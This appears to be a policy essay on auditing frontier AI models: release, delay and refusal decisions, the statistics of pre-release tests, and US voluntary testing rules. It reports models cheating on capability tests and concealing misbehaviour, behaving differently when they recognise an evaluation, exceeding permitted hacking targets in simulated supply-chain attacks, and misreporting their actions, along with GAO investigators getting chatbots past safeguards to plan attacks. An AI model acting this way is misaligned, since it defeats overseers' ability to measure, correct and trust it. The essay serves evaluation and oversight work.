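The mildest consequence of an audit is that its findings are published. On 3 September, the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Customers and researchers could take this into account, but the release went ahead. Publication works best when readers can act on the finding, for example by keeping the model away from sensitive systems. It does little for people who never chose to use the model but may still be harmed by it.

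A developer can instead release the model under conditions. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its safety framework for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It released the model but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity functions. It planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 per cent, which left 8.5 per cent for the filters to catch.

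Release conditions work best when the developer can separate the danger from the rest of the product. For example, a company can block most customers from using a model to write exploits and still sell them a coding assistant. It's much harder to see what condition would address a model that misreports its own actions, since it could do so in any task.

Delaying a release makes sense if the company can use the time to fix the problem, but the delay needs to end with a test. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra 27 days later, after strengthening its safeguards.

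Refusal means that the developer does not release the model. GPT-6.1 Astra came closest. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. Besides being more deceptive, the model tended to go beyond its tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Rai wrote that OpenAI had shelved the release. It is hard to tell which it was until OpenAI says what would lead it to release the model.

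A company may still use a model internally after refusing to release it. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but that it has an "extremely high bar" when it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A model below that bar could still be good enough for the company's own engineers. OpenAI went further with the research model behind the Hugging Face incident by quarantining its weights. Auditors should therefore state whether a finding applies to external release, internal use or both.

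All of these were company decisions. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran the tests it cited for holding GPT-6.1 Astra back, and chose the response, and could have chosen a different one. It deserves credit for giving up a planned launch, but the decision is weak evidence of what a company would do if an outsider found the problem and the managers disagreed.

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and said that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The rationale is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful one takes its place. But the change makes the company's response to a bad finding depend on how close its competitors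 are, which no auditor of the model can assess. Competitors are most likely to be close behind when commercial pressure is greatest.

### The cost of waiting

Anthropic nevertheless delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by then, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He called six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead and about 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to twelve months.

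Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and spoke of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI also reported great cost and delays to its research after pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Neither company gave a figure for the cost.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, doubts that Anthropic gave up much, because its products kept arriving on schedule and nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see the day training began. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An evaluator with access to the company's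 plans and computing records could confirm both dates, which would make a voluntary delay much more credible.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The company also joined major share indexes that day, and funds that track them had to buy its shares, so the rise doesn't show that waiting has no financial cost. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

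Safeguards and delays can also harm the public. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including the defense of computer systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced models speed up medicine as much as he expects, delaying a safe model by six weeks will lead to deaths. An auditor who asks for more time should therefore be able to say what the extra tests might reveal.

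Amodei warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, and that this induces others to race too. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, and it wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. An equal wait for all of them would remove part of the pressure to race, because none would lose its place to another. Chinese developers would still gain on them, so the case for a long compulsory wait depends on the size of the American lead and on whether China would agree to something similar.

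How much an audit delays a launch also depends on when the auditor starts. If the work begins only when the model is ready to sell, every week of auditing delays the launch by a week. An auditor who began on the first day of internal use in the invented timeline would have three months before the launch, and could spend the last days checking only what had changed. Problems found early are also often easier to fix. If OpenAI had acted on what its internal team saw in late May, it might have needed to stop only a few research runs. By August, it had paused reinforcement learning on all its latest models intended for release.

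## How far tests before release can be trusted

Delaying a release for extra weeks of testing is justified only if the results are reliable. A test that finds no problems can mislead for four reasons. The testers may have run too few trials, or failed to bring out what the model can do. The model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Or the test may have differed from real use in a way that mattered.

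### What a clean run rules out

Suppose testers send a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of it refusing all 300 is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. By the rule of three, the upper bound after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n.

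Three hundred trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million comparable uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but testers would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one in a million.

The bound is also too low if many of the trials resemble each other. Testers often run each scenario several times, and a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. Suppose the 300 trials were 60 scenarios run five times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario. The standard correction divides 300 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the testers would have the equivalent of 100 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise to 3 per cent.

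No such correction works for attackers, because they don't choose their requests at random. An attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt, so the attempts depend on one another. Once something works, the attacker can repeat it and pass it on to thousands of others. The 1 per cent bound holds for requests like those in the test, but an attacker looks for requests the testers never thought of. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, even an attacker who learned nothing would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts.

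In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested whether four released chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) would help plan an attack. GAO published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a mass-casualty attack scenario and two to an electrical grid attack scenario. Safeguards intervened on all four, but the investigators got usable information from each within 12 hours. After consulting experts and doing their own research, they judged the plans largely viable. The plans also had errors, such as roads in the wrong place, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

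OpenAI's reply to GAO illustrates why a low failure rate per response is weak evidence that a model is safe. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the company reviewed 325 responses, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that it said three fell short of its policies. On that count, a benchmark that scored each response separately would have given ChatGPT over 99 per cent. GAO nevertheless maintains that ChatGPT supplied information someone could use in an attack. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate what came from ChatGPT from what the investigators had added.

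GAO tested each chatbot in only one scenario. It agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, that the tests captured a single point in time, and that they did not support comparisons between the chatbots. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any success rate from 5 to 100 per cent, so the tests do not establish how often a determined person would succeed. They do show that the safeguards could fail, because one failure is enough to show that.

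The tests are much weaker evidence about how much danger the chatbots add. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no baseline for what the investigators could have achieved without a chatbot. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

### Ability that a test fails to bring out

Running many trials doesn't help if each one gives the model too little opportunity to succeed. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network built as the institute's hardest hacking test. AISI had not planted a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median was about 15 hours.

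If AISI had stopped every run at five hours, it would have recorded 12 failures out of 12. The exact formula, which is better than the rule of three for so few trials, gives an upper bound of 22 per cent on the success rate. That bound would have been reasonable for five-hour attempts, but it would have badly understated the model's ability, because the model always succeeded when it had more time.

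AISI has found more generally that raising the limit on computing changes measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. It describes the Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve them. AISI had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, so even experienced testers can misjudge how much capability they have not yet seen.

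Cheating creates a different problem, because a high score may not show whether the model has the ability being tested. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR estimates this from over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

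| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; the estimate is far beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure means assuming that the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success means assuming that it could. METR had no honest attempt to show which assumption was right. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

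METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion is plausible, but METR based it on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its own measurement added little support. METR also warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions.

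More than one tester has found models cheating on tests. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. The Decoder reports that common tactics included searching online for solutions and attacking systems outside the evaluation target.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in 2025 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about rules against covert actions such as secretly breaking a restriction. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training examples, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

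The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The rate of covert behaviour could therefore be higher than 0.4 per cent in real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, but the researchers could not estimate how much higher.

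AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release was a less straightforward case. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking exercises, each run five times. Each exercise specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. In most of them, the model began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and had internet access that someone seemed to have left on by accident. A second AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and the people, so the tested model could not harm anyone. AISI switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

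The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software the target uses. The model reached the last stage, an attempt to deliver the code, in 29.2 per cent of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs hit their limit while the model was stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

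AISI looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often broken the rules in early testing. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, cut the attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the lower rate would be roughly 2 to 20 per cent. The added sentence made more difference than the choice between some models, and an auditor can't assume that every customer will include it.

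Souly and colleagues consider Astra's awareness of the simulation the main potential limitation of their results. Astra often pointed out real flaws in the simulation and sometimes cited them to justify an attack. It appeared to do this more than the older OpenAI models, which may explain part of the increase in attacks. However, it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. In one case, it called a 64-character string fake because it counted only 63 characters. The researchers think Astra may have used the simulation to justify attacks it would have made anyway.

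In the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, awareness of being tested made the models behave better, so a test would understate the danger. In AISI's test, it may have made Astra behave worse, since an attack on a simulated victim hurts nobody. An auditor who learns only that a model suspected a test can't tell whether the result understates or overstates the danger.

### Conditions unlike real use

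OpenAI's own testing put the same two models in the opposite order. In the test it built after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. (*Path to Astra* gives 56 per cent for Sol on what seems to be the same test, a difference that an auditor would ask OpenAI to explain.)

Astra appeared to have stopped exceeding its limits in OpenAI's test, but in AISI's it did so more than any earlier OpenAI model tested. Both results can be accurate. AISI's scenarios resembled a July incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during an AISI evaluation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). AISI also told the model that wrote the scenarios what kinds of situation were likely to produce such behaviour. Its 29.2 per cent is therefore the rate in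 situations chosen to elicit it, and nobody knows how often customers create them.

More trials would not settle the disagreement unless they covered both kinds of scenario. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Even if every task had gone perfectly, which OpenAI does not claim, the upper bound of about 1 failure in 18,000 would apply only to similar coding tasks, not to a long hacking exercise in which every permitted approach has already failed.

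Zero Energy was unrealistic in several ways, some of which made it too easy. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to an attack. AISI turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

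Other differences could make a real company easier to attack than Zero Energy. AISI's network was small and had no real users or old systems, both of which give attackers openings. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into Zero Energy in the same test, but that offers little reassurance to someone who runs a network full of outdated software.

GAO's tests avoided most of these problems because the investigators used the chatbots as sold, with their safeguards running. But SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that its moderation policies vary by user, and that the paid American accounts GAO used are lower-risk than free or foreign ones. If so, GAO's result for Grok may not hold for a free account abroad.

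### What auditors can do about it

More trials would help, but they cost money. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at Zero Energy is $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 3,000 would cost about $500,000, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their lowest assurance level. Auditors can save some money by stopping early where the estimate is already precise and running more trials where it is uncertain. AISI's open-source tool optstop helps them do this. Auditors should also add a new scenario before repeating an old one again.

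To find out how much a model can do, auditors need a helpful-only version of it and enough time and computing power to see where its scores level off. If the score is still rising at the largest budget they have, they should report it as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. They also need to read the transcripts for cheating, fix the tasks that allowed it, and run those tasks again. If they can't do this before the release date, they can follow METR and publish the result under each way of counting the cheating.

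Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. AISI made its simulation more realistic by giving the simulating model tools for details it tended to get wrong, and by letting it go back and correct its mistakes. This leaves fewer clues that the model is being tested, but some may remain. Auditors can also compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. AISI's tools also sometimes missed suspicions that Astra did write down.

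An auditor with access to the model's internals could look for activity that occurs when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. A large change would suggest that the ordinary test results were misleading. If nothing changed, recognising a test might not affect the model's behaviour, or the auditor might have suppressed the wrong activity. Goyal and colleagues' mixed results with lie detectors are a reason not to rely on such methods alone.

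After release, auditors can check their results against actual use. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations will probably not appear in a test of 300, but it should happen about ten times in a million conversations. Monitoring will catch it only if someone knows what to look for, and by then it may have done harm. Covert tests like GAO's, run on ordinary accounts, can find failures before criminals do.

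Developers' own follow-up tests need the same independent check. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced the 325 responses and reported that the model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company verified this. Replaying old requests also tests only whether the new model resists the old attack, but a real attacker who was refused would try something else.

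To learn how far to trust their tests, auditors could record before release how often they expect each kind of failure in use, then compare these forecasts with what happens. Without many such comparisons, nobody can say whether a 29 per cent failure rate in a simulation corresponds to one failure in ten real exercises or one in ten thousand.

### Can an audit show that a model is safe?

No finite set of tests can prove that a model is safe, but an audit that finds no danger is evidence that there is none if the audit would probably have found any that existed.

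To interpret a clean audit result, a reader needs to know how often the audit would catch a serious problem. Suppose someone estimates a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a serious hidden problem, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds none. If the audit would catch such a problem 80 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 5 per cent (0.2 × 0.2, divided by 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8). If it would catch one only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 15 per cent.

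Auditors can measure how often they catch known kinds of problem by planting examples, such as the hidden objective in the auditing game that Goyal and colleagues describe. This method cannot cover kinds of problem that no one has thought of. AISI considers its methods good at finding failures related to past incidents, but calls detecting new kinds an "urgent and open technical question".

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. This was evidence that OpenAI's monitoring caught a decent share of it. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that traditional tests before release cannot establish whether models have improved or monitoring is catching less, because that takes deep access to the developer's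 internal systems.

An audit comes closest to showing that a model is safe when it finds that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If a helpful-only version fails at the early steps of making a weapon, even with a large budget and expert help, a novice using the released product is very unlikely to complete the later ones. The auditor can conclude this without predicting how the model would behave or how well its filters would hold. If the model has the ability, the case for safety depends on its safeguards and tendencies, and nobody has shown that passing tests of either predicts a low failure rate against determined attackers or in unfamiliar situations.

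Even if a test correctly finds that a model cannot do something, the next model may be able to. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every run it completed.

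## How the United States uses pre-release testing and audits

No U.S. federal law requires developers to have advanced models tested before release. At the start of December 2026, federal testing depended on companies' promises and on an executive order that invites developers to take part. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws, but these mostly cover what companies must document and disclose.

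### Promises and reports, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Biden White House that they would test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Independent experts were to do part of the testing. The companies chose the experts, and only the companies could hold a model back.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (the arithmetic steps in training, a rough measure of a model's scale) to report the results of the model's safety tests to the Commerce Department. Developers ran these tests themselves, and the order gave the government no power to stop a release. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

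Government staff were able to test some models themselves. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not make the testing public or cover the other frontier developers.

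The Trump administration kept the voluntary approach but moved its focus from safety to security. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes the administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 as a roadmap for keeping the American lead in AI. The plan recommended that CAISI test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It directs the government's own work, so it put no duty on companies.

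### The executive order of June 2026

A draft of Trump's executive order on AI, which Politico published on 22 May 2026, asked developers for 90 days of access to their most capable models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant's account that Trump had been due to sign that version but held off after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. The order he signed on 2 June asks for no more than 30 days. Defense One noted the change in its headline, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

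*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register as Executive Order 14409, sets up a three-step process. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

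Under the order, the 30 days run up to the day the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 May. The government could examine it from 30 January, but the developer could still change it in the two months between March and May, and the order doesn't provide for a second examination.

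The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) contrasts the NSA with a civilian body such as NIST.

The order doesn't specify what should happen if the tests go badly. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, so a developer could release a model the day after receiving alarming results. It also doesn't call for a finding on whether the model is safe to release. The benchmark classifies models as covered or not covered, so the process is a third-party assessment, not an audit.

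The government has other ways to stop a model, however. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not change export controls, and that a model designated for its cyber capabilities is a strong candidate for them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how this affects companies' willingness to comply. Developers have good reason to decline voluntary testing if they expect it to lead to a forced suspension.

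The same briefing says the voluntary process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that a federal store of sensitive details about frontier models would attract attackers, and that the order provides no new money.

### A framework the public cannot read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which was to set out confidentiality terms and how companies take part. On 3 August, the White House said the framework was finished, but according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The following day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order classifies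 the benchmark but not the framework, though an official said that not being classified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said that it does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would share the review. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* adds that the framework gives the government no authority to delay or prevent a release.

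It isn't clear which companies have joined. Nolan wrote that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), published eight days later, reported that the White House had not announced any agreements. Both accounts may be right if the companies agreed in private, but a customer can't find out whether a given model went through the review.

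The government reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers then examine something close to the product people will use, but if they find a serious problem, it has to be fixed just before launch, when a delay hurts the developer most.

One reported term would keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, log all access to it, and limit its use by the developer's own employees. This would partly extend the framework to internal use, which most earlier American policy ignored. But a company could use the model freely before submitting it, and the review would miss models that a company never plans to release, such as the one mainly behind the Hugging Face break-in.

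The framework appears to exclude models with published weights. If the aim is to catch dangers before they become irreversible, these models need testing more than closed ones do. Nolan also points out that the framework leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those developers might not have joined a voluntary American scheme anyway. American developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

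Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Opponents of regulation also criticized the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the government was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that people could see and question what it did.

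There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed account of what counts as a dangerous hacking skill might help attackers. The government could publish the names of the participating companies, the length of the review and the rules on confidentiality without creating either risk.

### The White House Accord

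On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding".

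The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team must check that this monitoring works, and then an independent external auditor or evaluator must do the same. An independent board committee is to receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

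The Accord covers more of a company's work than the June order does. It includes biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks, applies during training, and gives outside auditors a regular role. However, these auditors judge whether a company's controls operate "as intended", a standard the company sets for itself. An auditor could truthfully report that the company ran all its planned tests and that every alarm worked, without saying whether the results justified releasing the model.

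The Accord's four commitments don't tie the outside assessment to a release date, so it could take place months after launch. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, but until they agree, each can choose its own auditor and criteria. For example, OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling the Accord, although the four assessors had very different levels of access.

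| Instrument | Who tests | What they test | When | Must companies take part? | Who can stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | The company, with experts it chooses | Misuse and other safety risks | Before release | No | The company |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | The company, which reports to the Commerce Department | Dangerous capabilities of very large models | During development | Yes, they must report | The company |
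| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | CAISI, with the developer | National security risks | Not fixed | No | The company |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026, and its framework, August 2026 | Federal agencies; the NSA's director decides which models count | Cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No | The company, unless the government uses separate powers |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The company, an internal team and an outside auditor | Whether the company's controls work | Monitoring during training and deployment; no date for the outside assessment | No | The company, including its board |

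### The case for voluntary testing

In the opening section of Executive Order 14409, the administration argues that the United States leads in AI because it refuses to burden developers with regulation, and that the country's defenders need the best models quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, added that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions with broad input from those concerned, which is hard to reconcile with a framework that only its participants can read.

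Speed is an advantage of the voluntary route. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the framework was complete by its deadline, two months after the order. Congress has discussed frontier AI bills for much longer without passing one.

A better argument is that the tests aren't good enough to be a legal condition for release. The same model can look safe in one set of scenarios and reckless in another, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's tests and AISI's. A statute that made release depend on one particular test would block some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones. It would also take years to amend, while agencies can rewrite a voluntary benchmark in weeks.

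Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and concerns a single national rulebook, not the cost of mandatory testing before release.

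Opponents reply that a voluntary scheme works least well on the companies that need it most. A developer that is behind its rivals or suspects its model would score badly can decline to take part, and under a secret framework nobody outside would notice. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, and that private testing organisations lack the staff and security clearances to provide it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

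The opponents are right that developers should have to take part, though the administration has the better case against fixing the tests in law. A statute could require developers to undergo testing and let an agency choose and revise the tests. This would also be more predictable for companies than a voluntary review backed by export controls and sudden suspensions.

### What the Federation of American Scientists would change

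In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch an error. The order gives the director slightly less control than this suggests, since the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security develop the benchmark together and the director must consult other officials, though the director still makes the final decision.

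Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work almost entirely for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, and they already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when authorising cloud services that an outside assessor has examined.

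This would stop developers from paying their own examiners, but it would solve only part of the problem Liu starts from. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the laboratories and already pays several of them. A laboratory that told the NSA that the agency's threshold was wrong would be criticising its own sponsor. It might well do so, since laboratory engineers often disagree with officials, but a second assessor answering to Congress or to NIST would make the check stronger.

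Liu's other proposal is easier to carry out. The order doesn't say what qualifies a company as a trusted partner, a status that brings early access to the most capable models. The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital group could then check whether it qualified, instead of wondering whether larger companies had better contacts.

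### The state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

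SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, which the federal instruments don't, but it doesn't require an audit. A developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by disclosing that, and state officials can't block a model's release because its report is worrying.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee the developers. Unlike the other two, Illinois' SB 315 also requires an independent audit every year from 2028.

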